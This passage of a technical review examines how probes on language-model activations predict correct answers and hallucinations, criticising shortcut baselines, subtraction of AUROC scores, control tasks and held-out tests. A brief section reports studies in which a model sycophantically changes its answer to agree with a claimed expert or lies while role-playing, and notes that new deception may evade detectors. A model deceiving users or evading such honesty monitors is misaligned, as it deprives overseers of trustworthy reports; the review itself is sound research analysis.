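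On HotpotQA, the researchers removed yes-or-no questions and questions that offer two options. The encoder then did barely better than chance, while the probe still had an AUROC of 0.73. Removing yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka made much less difference. The 70B model gave similar results. On the full ParaRel set, the encoder predicted the larger model's errors even better than the smaller one's, so the probe led by only 0.04. On new subjects, however, the encoder's predictions were nearly useless.

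Seo and colleagues observe that the gap between the probe and the encoder is larger in the controlled datasets, and infer that a probe draws more on model-side information once the shortcuts are gone. The results only partly support this. The gap doubled on ParaRel, but it hardly changed on Mintaka and roughly halved on Explain. On ParaRel, only the test questions appear to have changed, so the same trained probe produced both scores and cannot have started using different information. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. On HotpotQA without the two-way choices, the probe led the encoder by 0.18 in AUROC but by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy (76.3% against 76.0%).

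### Confidence in a one-word answer

The same experiments include a much simpler predictor that does not take activations as input. Seo and colleagues added "You must answer in only one word" to the prompt and averaged the probabilities the model gave its most likely first tokens. They used the training data only to choose how many tokens to average, from 1 to 30, and where to put the cut-off, which does not affect AUROC.

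The first token of a response to an ordinary prompt may reveal little about whether the model knows the fact, because answers often begin by repeating the name in the question. When LLaMA was asked to explain "Breaking Dawn", it favoured a first token that repeated the title. When it was also told to answer in one word, it favoured "Tw", the start of "Twilight", the series the book belongs to.

On the new ParaRel subjects, the one-word confidence score had a higher AUROC than the probe for both the 8B model (0.731 against 0.703) and the 70B model (0.745 against 0.687). The one-word instruction made most of the difference, since confidence under the ordinary prompt reached only about 0.60 for either model. One-word confidence also scored higher than the probe on HotpotQA without the two-way choices, and on Mintaka with both controls in place. It scored lower on Explain, where the answers don't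 fit in one word.

On the original ParaRel questions, however, the same score reached only 0.692, far behind the probe and well behind the small encoder. Seo and colleagues argue that a single number has too little room for information about the question's subject. But a confidence score can be high for every question in an easy subject and low for every question in a hard one, as in Taubenfeld and colleagues' imaginary model. A likelier reason for the score's stability is that its fitting gave it no way to learn any subject's success rate, so it wasn't relying on those rates when the subjects changed. It's unclear how well the score separates known from unknown facts within one subject, because the AUROC covers all 16 test subjects together.

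On the new ParaRel subjects, combining the one-word score with the probe did better than either alone for the 8B model (0.761), but for the 70B model it did worse than the confidence score alone (0.708).

### What the subtraction measures

The fourth step of the method assumes that two kinds of information add up:

AUROC(question and model) ≈ AUROC(question) + AUROC(model)

This cannot be literally true, because a useless predictor has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. Adding worthless information to the encoder's 0.826 would give 1.326. Seo and colleagues also offer a sounder justification, which treats the difference as a marginal contribution, meaning the amount a score rises when one source of information is added to another. But a marginal contribution depends on what information was already included. Suppose two independent signals with normally distributed scores each reach an AUROC of 0.70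 alone. Together they reach about 0.77. The second signal's contribution, calculated by subtraction, is then 0.07, even though it is exactly as informative as the first.

Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they test whether a new marker improves a forecast of disease. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, note that a statistically significant marker may barely raise the AUROC if the existing forecast is already good. Similarly, the encoder's score on the original ParaRel set leaves the probe little room to improve on it. A gap of 0.06 above 0.83 is therefore not directly comparable to a gap of 0.13 above 0.58.

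One remedy is to convert the scores to a scale on which independent signals do add up. For normally distributed predictors, *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* gives the approximation

AUROC = Φ(σ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ² measures how much of the variation in risk the forecast explains. Solving for σ² before and after adding a marker, and subtracting, gives the marker's contribution. Applied to ParaRel with the 8B model, this puts the probe's contribution beyond the encoder at 1.18 on the original questions and 0.50 on the new subjects. With the 70B model it falls from 0.92 to 0.46. Even on HotpotQA, where the gap in AUROC grew from 0.10 to 0.18 without the two-way choices, the contribution drops from 0.93 to 0.73. The probe's scores may well not be normally distributed, so these figures are rough. But they reverse the direction of the change,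 which is reason enough not to read the growing gaps as growing self-awareness.

Subtracting separate scores can also hide information that the activations add. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Such cases are fairly rare, so a probe on this representation would score below a baseline that sees only the word, and the difference would be negative even though the representation adds information. The paper recommends training one probe on the baseline and the representation together and another on the baseline alone, then subtracting the second score from the first. For a probe that predicts correctness, this would mean giving it the encoder's vector as well as the activations.

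Kirin (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a 2.6-billion-parameter model and synthetic logic puzzles. The probe read the hidden states just before the model's final-answer line. On 599 puzzles, adding the hidden states to a baseline of surface features of the answer, such as its length and the model's token confidence, raised the AUROC by 0.095. When Kirin added the number of proof steps and the prompt length to the baseline, the gain shrank to 0.032, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.098. On another 680 puzzles, adding the same two facts hardly changed the gain (0.111 before, 0.106 after). Facts about the question can therefore account for much of a probe's apparent contribution on one sample and almost none of it on another, even when the same program generated both.

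The most serious problem with the method seems to be that an 8-billion-parameter model probably extracts more information from a question than a 22.7-million-parameter encoder does, and a joint baseline does not solve this. LLaMA's activations may encode that a name is obscure, that a question has two plausible readings, or that it requires three facts instead of one. These are all properties of the question, but a small encoder may miss them, and the subtraction would then count them as self-awareness. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier trained on question text scored below a probe on the activations on every task. The paper's explanation is that the activations also reflect what the model knows, but the ranking would be the same if they only captured the question better than the classifier did. The choice of encoder can even determine which approach scores higher. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues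 used a much richer embedding of the question than Sentence-BERT supplies, and on TriviaQA it beat their activation-based direction for five of six models.

Subtracting the baseline understates what the activations contribute where the baseline is already high, and a weak encoder overstates it. Because these two main errors have opposite effects, neither the 0.06 on the original ParaRel nor the 0.13 on the new subjects can serve as an estimate of how much a probe learns about the model.

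A high encoder score does not show that the probe relies on the shortcut, either. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction*, a revised version of the paper, concludes in its abstract that existing detection methods "rely heavily on benchmark hacking". But the encoder's 0.826 shows only that a predictor can succeed on ParaRel by recognising the subject. A probe that read the model's knowledge fact by fact would also give higher scores in subjects where the model knows more, so its predictions would overlap with the encoder's without depending on the same cue. The probe's own fall from 0.888 to 0.703 on new subjects is better evidence of reliance, though it could have other causes, such as the new subjects being harder to predict.

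### Why random labels do not catch this

Researchers often test a probe by training it again on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* because they were concerned about memorisation. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb throughout the data. Nothing in ELMo could encode these tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising which word had which tag.

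A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could have reached most of its accuracy on the real task by memorising the tag for each word, so its score is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

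The control works for parts of speech because the same words appear in both the training and test sentences. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser. In most correctness experiments, however, every test question is new, so memorising the label for one question does not help with another. If a researcher shuffles the labels across all the training questions, any probe will score about 0.5 on the test questions, whatever it would learn from the real labels.

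A probe that detects only a question's subject can still have high selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats as a sign that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The probe from the earlier example, which detects only whether a question is about geography or history, has an AUROC of 0.8125 with the real labels. Shuffling all the labels gives both subjects a success rate of about 60%, so the subject no longer helps predict the label and the AUROC drops to 0.5. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the subject as well as their link to the model's knowledge, so the drop doesn't show which of the two the probe was using.

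*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels only to check that a score depends on the match between labels and activations, and not merely on label balance or the fitting procedure. Its second control, a predictor given only short strings of characters from the input text, can reveal a shortcut in the wording.

Shuffling the labels only within each subject would expose the geography and history probe's shortcut. Geography keeps its 90% success rate and history its 30%, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn these rates. Its AUROC is 0.8125, the same as with the real labels, which shows that the original probe read nothing beyond the subject. This test works only for groups that the researcher has identified in advance, whereas the sentence encoder does not need the groups to be specified. In every controlled dataset that Seo and colleagues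 built, the encoder still predicted the 8B model's success somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.64, so the questions still contained unidentified cues.

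## Testing on topics and datasets the probe has not seen

Researchers can also expose a shortcut by testing the probe on topics absent from its training data, which is called a topic-held-out split. They usually train on all topics but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this until they have tested on every topic. A stricter version holds out a whole dataset, which changes the topics, the format of the questions, and often the way researchers marked the answers.

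When the test set contains a single new topic, the geography and history shortcut stops working. All the questions share that topic, so the model's success rate on it cannot help to rank them, and the probe has had no chance to learn cues specific to it. The probe can still use cues that work in every topic, such as how famous a name is. If the test set mixes several new topics, as in the ParaRel experiment, a probe can also score better by recognising which topics look obscure.

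Pooling scores from different held-out topics can distort the AUROC. Suppose a probe learns only the model's overall success rate on its training questions. It gives every geography question 0.3 when trained on history, and every history question 0.9 when trained on geography. The pooled scores have an AUROC of 0.1875, which is 1 minus the earlier 0.8125, although the AUROC within each subject is still 0.5. Averaging the AUROCs of the held-out topics avoids this distortion.

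### Truth probes and negation

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, ran an early experiment that tested truth probes on topics held out of training. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they filled in a template from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false version with a value from another row. Their probe was a small neural network that read one hidden state per sentence. At the best layer, its accuracy on held-out topics averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b, where guessing gives about 50%. The same classifier reached 54% with sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model.

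About half the sentences in each topic were true, so the topic could not have predicted the label. Azaria and Mitchell held topics out for a different reason. They wanted to stop the probe from learning which combinations of words count as true within a topic, so that it would have to extract what the model "believes". But the sentences were built in much the same way in every topic, and few contained a negation. The probe did less well on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76 depending on the layer. It classified about 70% of them as true when only 49% were, and Azaria and Mitchell suggest that it may have accepted anything plausible.

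Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes on LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On ordinary scientific facts the probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. They were 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts, which is worse than guessing, and 43% to 56% accurate on negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann then added to the training data the affirmative version of every test sentence, along with negated sentences from the other topic. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%.

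A score below chance means the probe has learned a property that is negatively correlated with truth in negated sentences. It might detect whether the things named in a sentence belong together. "Earth" and "orbiting the sun" belong together, so the affirmative sentence is true and the negated one is false. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that coincide with truth in such data, including "true and contains no negation" and "commonly believed". A probe for any of these properties could pass the topic-held-out test, because they coincide with truth in every topic. A deception probe that passes such a test could likewise be detecting a property that only coincides with deception in the test data.

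Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Truth is universal*. They found two directions in the activations that separate true sentences from false ones. One points from false to true for both affirmative and negated sentences, while the other reverses when sentences are negated. Both directions separate true from false affirmative sentences, so a probe trained only on those learns a mixture of the two.

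In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes for truth at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, meaning they ranked almost every false negation above almost every true one. In the middle layers, the probes did well on both affirmative and negated statements.

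The relative strength of the two directions changed along with the results. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation in the activations and the stable one for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the shares were about equal, and by layer 16 the stable direction had the larger share. A researcher who tested a layer-6 probe only on unseen cities would have seen a nearly perfect score and had no reason to suspect a problem.

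However, layer depth does not explain the 2023 failures. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, where the stable direction should dominate. The older model, the more flexible probe or the more varied sentences might be responsible, but nobody seems to have tested which.

Poulis and colleagues also found failures that did not involve negation. They asked how many cities in a list are in a given country, so the harder statements required the same knowledge as the simple ones. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal that the first probe missed. Probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. The harder statements were also longer, so length could account for part of the drop.

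### Holding out a whole dataset

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a version of the subject shortcut in RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers based on supplied material. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. LLaMA-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of the data-to-text answers, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71. Four published results for detectors that use the model's internal states ranged from 0.70 to 0.75.

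One of these detectors, ReDeEP, combines attention scores with a measure of how much the model's stored knowledge alters its output. Its AUROC was 0.73 overall but 0.40 within the data-to-text task. A logistic regression on the activations identified data-to-text prompts, which contain JSON, with an AUROC of 1.0.

Dubanowska and colleagues then took five detectors tuned or trained on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. All five scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The researchers conclude that generalisation outside the training data is "currently out of reach". But the low scores reflect how weak the detectors already were as much as a failure to transfer. A plain logistic regression scored 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. In a separate test of transfer between tasks, it scored 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on and 0.45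 to 0.56 on the others.

Results since then are more mixed:

- In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluEval, another hallucination dataset, scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries.
- *TriLens* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.85 over 12 transfers between four datasets, with none below 0.79. Azaria and Mitchell's method averaged 0.68 on the same transfers.
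- *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained on two datasets and tested on a third, and neither its new method nor a linear probe transferred reliably.

For three of the four models in *Grounding Probes*, question-answering scores were higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, probably because HaluEval, the new dataset, was easier. A transfer score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a probe trained on the target dataset. The detector in *TriLens* uses the entropy of the next-token predictions at each layer, which measures how spread out they are. That entropy could rise on every difficult question, whatever answer the model gives, so good transfer does not rule out that the detector relies on difficulty.

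More varied training data doesn't necessarily make a probe work as well on new datasets as on those it was trained on. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used 29 datasets in *Latent Undertow* to train probes to flag malicious prompts. On new prompts from the same datasets, their linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. When they held out one dataset at a time, the AUROC of their five probe designs fell to between 0.81 and 0.92.

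A held-out test is more informative when a baseline is also run on it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a predictor on only the wording of the probe's source data, tests it unchanged on the target data, and calls its score the transfer floor. For probes trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish-English translations, the floor was 0.49 in accuracy, while the published probes reached 0.97, so short strings of words cannot explain the probes' success. When the source data was affirmative statements about cities and the target was negated ones, the floor was 0.35, which shows that even a predictor with no access to a model can score below chance.

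*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares its probe with a stronger baseline, an 8-billion-parameter text encoder, and holds out each of 14 topics in turn. The probe predicts how much a model prefers one task to another, not whether an answer is right, but the design would suit correctness probes. The probe beat the encoder on topics seen in training, and by a wider margin on held-out ones.

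### Why a failed transfer can hide a shared signal

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. In domain A, true statements have activations (1, 3) and false ones have (−1, −3). In domain B, true statements have (1, −3) and false ones have (−1, 3). The first number is positive for true statements and negative for false ones in both domains, while the second follows that pattern in domain A and reverses it in domain B.

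A probe trained on domain A by subtracting the average false activation from the average true one gets the direction (2, 6). In domain B, a true statement has the activation (1, −3), so the probe scores it 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16. It scores a false statement +16, so its AUROC there is 0. A probe trained on equal numbers of statements from both domains gets the direction (2, 0), which classifies every statement correctly. The first coordinate tracks truth in both domains, but the second also tracks truth in A, so data from A alone can't reveal which one generalizes.

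*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same argument about probes trained only in contexts where a model complies with its prompt. Such a probe cannot distinguish the truth from the answer the prompt prescribes, so it can fail in other contexts even though a linear classifier could still recover the truth from the activations. The remedy is to include test cases where the truth and the prescribed answer differ.

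In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five types of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type transferred well to the other four, but they scored about 0.55, barely above chance, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and a true one counted as a lie.

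A probe trained on the dishonest-person data and tested on the five types of statement had an AUROC of about 0.28. Its training labels were the opposite of literal truth, so we would expect a score below 0.5 if the probe still partly tracked literal truth. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

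Joint training could also succeed without any shared signal. In a modified version of the example, true and false statements have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in domain A, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in domain B, so the model stores truth in a different number for each domain. A joint probe learns the direction (1, 1) and classifies every statement in both domains correctly, but it does so by adding two separate signals and would not work in a third domain where truth is stored elsewhere. Ying and colleagues consider something like this possible, and they warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector. They tested their joint probe on new examples from the domains in its training set. A better test would be to leave a whole domain out of the joint training, and the results of David and colleagues suggest that the probe would then perform somewhat worse.

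The angle between two probes is also a poor guide to whether they share a signal. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by how much the test activations vary in each direction:

similarity = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

Here *w_A* and *w_B* are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicted transfer AUROC almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.56. The high R² is not very surprising, because a good probe trained on the test domain gives scores close to the labels, so another probe whose scores correlate with those scores will also do well.

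More importantly, the ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including definitions and empirical facts, even though the transfer AUROC for that pair was 0.99. So the nearly perpendicular directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found are only weak evidence that their datasets lack a common signal.

### Balancing the labels

If a probe fails on new datasets because it has learned shortcuts, removing the shortcuts from the training labels might help. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues tried this with three small models in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026). They sampled 32 answers to each TriviaQA question and added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe reads the activation at the added word and predicts whether that word correctly describes the answer.

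| Answer | Word added | Label |
|---|---|---|
| right | True | appropriate |
| right | False | inappropriate |
| wrong | True | inappropriate |
| wrong | False | appropriate |

Every answer appears once with each word, and the researchers balanced the four classes. Half of the examples for any question are therefore "appropriate", regardless of how hard the question is or how long the answer is. The added word alone also doesn't predict whether an example is "appropriate". Bhandari and colleagues say that this design removes answer-only shortcuts "by construction".

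They trained a small neural network on the four classes and compared it with an ordinary network trained to predict correctness from the last token of the answer. Both networks were trained only on TriviaQA. The last column of the table is calculated from the published sizes of the test sets.

| Model | Test set | AUROC, four-class | AUROC, ordinary | Answers tested (four-class / ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
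| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 | 2,624 / 2,624 |
| Gemma-2-2b | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 | 856 / 2,572 |
| Gemma-2-2b | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 | 2,648 / 2,343 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 3,124 / 3,124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 | 2,917 / 2,918 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 | 710 / 2,883 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 | 2,818 / 1,184 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 | 2,695 / 2,695 |
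| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 | 2,751 / 2,751 |

The four-class probe did better in five of the six transfers to a new dataset, but only three of the six comparisons used test sets of matching size. In those three, it scored 0.02 and 0.07 higher in two and 0.01 lower in the other. PopQA is also a problem because Llama asked for clarification in 22% of its samples there, compared with about 1% on TriviaQA, and the automatic marking counted these replies as wrong. Kazei also saw sharp drops when he moved Gemma's correctness probes to PopQA.

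The labels may not have caused the improvement, because the two probes also read different tokens. An added "True" or "False" could prompt the model to evaluate the answer it has just read. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model whether a statement is correct changes the direction a probe learns and can improve transfer. Probes trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to simple facts about cities without such a question, but had an AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt included one. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose training an ordinary probe at the added word.

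The claim about shortcuts is also incomplete. Difficulty and the added word each predict nothing alone, but together they can predict a great deal. Suppose a model answers ten easy questions, getting eight right, and ten hard questions, getting two right. Adding each of the two words to each answer makes 40 examples.

| Questions | Word added | Examples | Appropriate | Score from difficulty and word |
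|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | True | 10 | 8 | high |
| easy | False | 10 | 2 | low |
| hard | True | 10 | 2 | low |
| hard | False | 10 | 8 | high |

The four classes are balanced, with ten examples each. A probe that treats "True" as correct after an easy question and "False" as correct after a hard one still gets 32 of the 40 examples right, for an AUROC of 0.80. A probe using only difficulty would also score 0.80 with ordinary labels, so the new labels make the shortcut harder to compute without weakening it.

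A linear probe given only the difficulty and the word could not use the combination of the two. Its AUROC in this example is exactly 0.5, whatever its weights. A neural network with hidden layers can easily learn the combination, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their networks may be doing something similar. Their best linear probes scored 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA, which is better evidence of a real correctness signal. It isn't conclusive, because the language model could have combined the difficulty with the word before the probe reads the activation.

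The published counts show how much a probe could rely on the shortcut. The TriviaQA test set has 2,000 questions. The researchers kept one right and one wrong answer to a question if the model produced both, and a single answer otherwise. Gemma's 2,624 answers must therefore come from 624 questions with both kinds of answer and 1,376 with a single answer.

Imagine a predictor that knows which questions Gemma always gets right and which it always gets wrong, but nothing about individual answers. Using the added word, it can label every example from those 1,376 questions correctly. It gives all examples from the other 624 questions the same middle score. These make up 1,248 of the 2,624 appropriate examples and 1,248 of the 2,624 inappropriate ones. The predictor loses credit only when it compares two examples with the middle score, so its AUROC is

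1 − ½ × (1,248 / 2,624)² = 0.89

The same calculation gives 0.83 for Qwen and 0.74 for Llama. The four-class probes scored 0.76, 0.73 and 0.69, below this limit for every model. No real probe would predict difficulty perfectly, but these scores are still consistent with the probes having learned nothing about individual answers. Testing them only on questions with both a right and a wrong answer would show whether they had, because difficulty and the added word together give an AUROC of exactly 0.5 there. By the same count, the existing test sets contain 624 such questions for Gemma, 818 for Qwen and 1,124 for Llama.

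## Well-known names and confident errors

Testing a probe on held-out topics does not stop it from relying on fame, though it isn't obvious that fame counts as a shortcut. Training data usually contains more about famous people, so a probe that responds to familiar names may be detecting something about what the model has learned. But a model can recognise a name and still get a fact about that person wrong.

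Cheang, Chan and colleagues studied such errors in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* To adapt their example, a model has read many texts that mention both Barack Obama and Chicago. This association helps the model answer where Obama began his political career, but misleads it about where he was born. If asked where an obscure person named Brenda Johnston was born, the model may answer "Portland" without having learned anything about her that suggests that answer.

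### Sorting errors by the influence of the name

The researchers had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Earlier research suggests that a model recalls such a fact in three steps. The early layers add information about the person to the activations of the name's tokens. In the middle layers, attention, which lets a token draw on the activations of earlier tokens, carries some of this information to the end of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the answer.

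Cheang and colleagues blocked the attention to the name and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. If P is the distribution before the block, Q the distribution after it, and M the average of the two, the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The shift, measured as Jensen-Shannon divergence with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With two possible answers, the shift is 0.53 if the block cuts the top answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, but only 0.01 if the block cuts it from 0.9 to 0.8.

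The threshold was the average shift across all correct answers. The researchers call a wrong answer with a shift above the threshold an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer an unassociated one.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes, and they are concentrated among famous people. In the lowest of three bins by Wikipedia page views, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors, and 94% were unassociated errors. In the highest bin, the figures were 52%, 14%, and 34%.

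Warning users with a perfect detector of unassociated errors would therefore be useful, but it would miss far more errors about famous people than about obscure ones. In the highest bin, the detector would flag 34 of every 100 answers and pass 66, of which 14 (21%) would be wrong. In the lowest bin, it would pass only 6 of every 100, of which about 1 (17%) would be wrong. These error rates are similar, so knowing how famous a person is would help little in finding the remaining errors.

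### What the detectors catch

To measure detection, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA, averaged over five random splits.

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
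| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral's last-token probe scored 0.92 and 0.63. Agreement among five sampled answers, which can be measured without access to activations, followed the same pattern (0.84 and 0.62 for LLaMA).

Page views come from outside the model, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Weighting the two scores by LLaMA's error counts gives their AUROC over all its answers:

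(7,381 × 0.87 + 1,406 × 0.48) / 8,787 = 0.81

A reader who saw only this figure would not know that page views are useless for about a sixth of the errors.

Refusal training gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. It then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. When the researchers trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

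Their explanation is that refusal training needs a pattern that the errors share. When the model draws little information from the name, the activations mostly reflect the wording of the prompt, so unassociated errors have similar activations. At layer 25, the last-token activations for unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. The average was about 0.2 for associated errors and for correct answers, because each activation contained information about a particular person.

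### How much the sorting builds in

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. But they sorted the errors by an internal measure and then found internal differences between the groups. An error counts as associated only if the name influenced it more than the name influences the average correct answer, so associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition. The sorting may also select confident errors, since blocking the name can change the probabilities more when one answer has nearly all the probability. That would help explain why the answer's probability scored only 0.49.

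The researchers concede part of this. Because the labels depend on blocking attention, they expected the block to strongly affect both correct answers and associated errors. They reply that they also corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token. Both changes affected correct answers and associated errors strongly, and unassociated errors much less. They call this "an independent validation", which seems too strong. The activations at the name supply the information that attention carries to the last token, so all three tests disrupt the same route at different points.

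The detection scores are a better reply, because sorting errors by the influence of the name does not remove other information from the activations. If LLaMA's activations clearly encoded whether an answer was true, a probe trained on correct answers and associated errors could have used that signal and should have scored well above 0.69.

Even 0.69 may overstate how well the probe detects truth. Every associated error lies above the threshold, while correct answers lie on both sides. Suppose half the correct answers fall below the threshold and the other half have shifts like those of the associated errors. A probe that detected only the size of the shift, and treated a stronger influence of the name as a sign of error, would then score ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. The probe on attention weights scored only 0.58, so this shortcut may not have mattered much. The kind of fact is another possible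 shortcut, as it was on ParaRel. Matching the correct answers and the errors on both the shift and the kind of fact would rule out these explanations.

### Familiarity as a state of the model

A name's familiarity varies between models, even though its page views are the same for all of them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes to tell real Polish people and places from invented ones, then checked whether the probes gave higher scores to names with more page views. The rank correlation was only 0.10 for Mistral-NeMo-12B, but 0.28 for PLLuM-12B, a version of that model trained further on Polish text. The same kind of training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The names and their page views were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

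Brzezinka also found that the familiarity score helped predict errors by two models after he controlled for page views and entity type. A familiarity probe can therefore provide information that page views do not.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for familiarity in a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. The team asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

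Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film title "12 Angry Men", while another responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title "20 Angry Men".

The researchers then steered the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations as it ran. Adding the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature led it to invent facts about a player who does not exist. The unknown-entity feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, while the known-entity feature increased it. This attention is the route that Cheang and colleagues blocked.

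However, the added direction was about twice as long as the activation itself, and a change that large may trigger effects that never occur in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the steering effect for the unknown-entity feature, raising abstentions from 33% to 79% of 400 questions. When they instead set the feature near the top of its natural range, abstentions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. They also took the feature's value from questions about unknown entities and used it in matched questions about known ones. This reproduced only 12% of the natural difference in abstentions, which could also be chance.

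Che and Li found larger effects with broader directions, which they computed by subtracting the average activation for one group of entities from the average for the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known names the values of unknown ones reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstentions, but the reverse swap removed only 7% of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. Something related to familiarity seems to affect whether these models answer, but no one has found a single direction that accounts for it.

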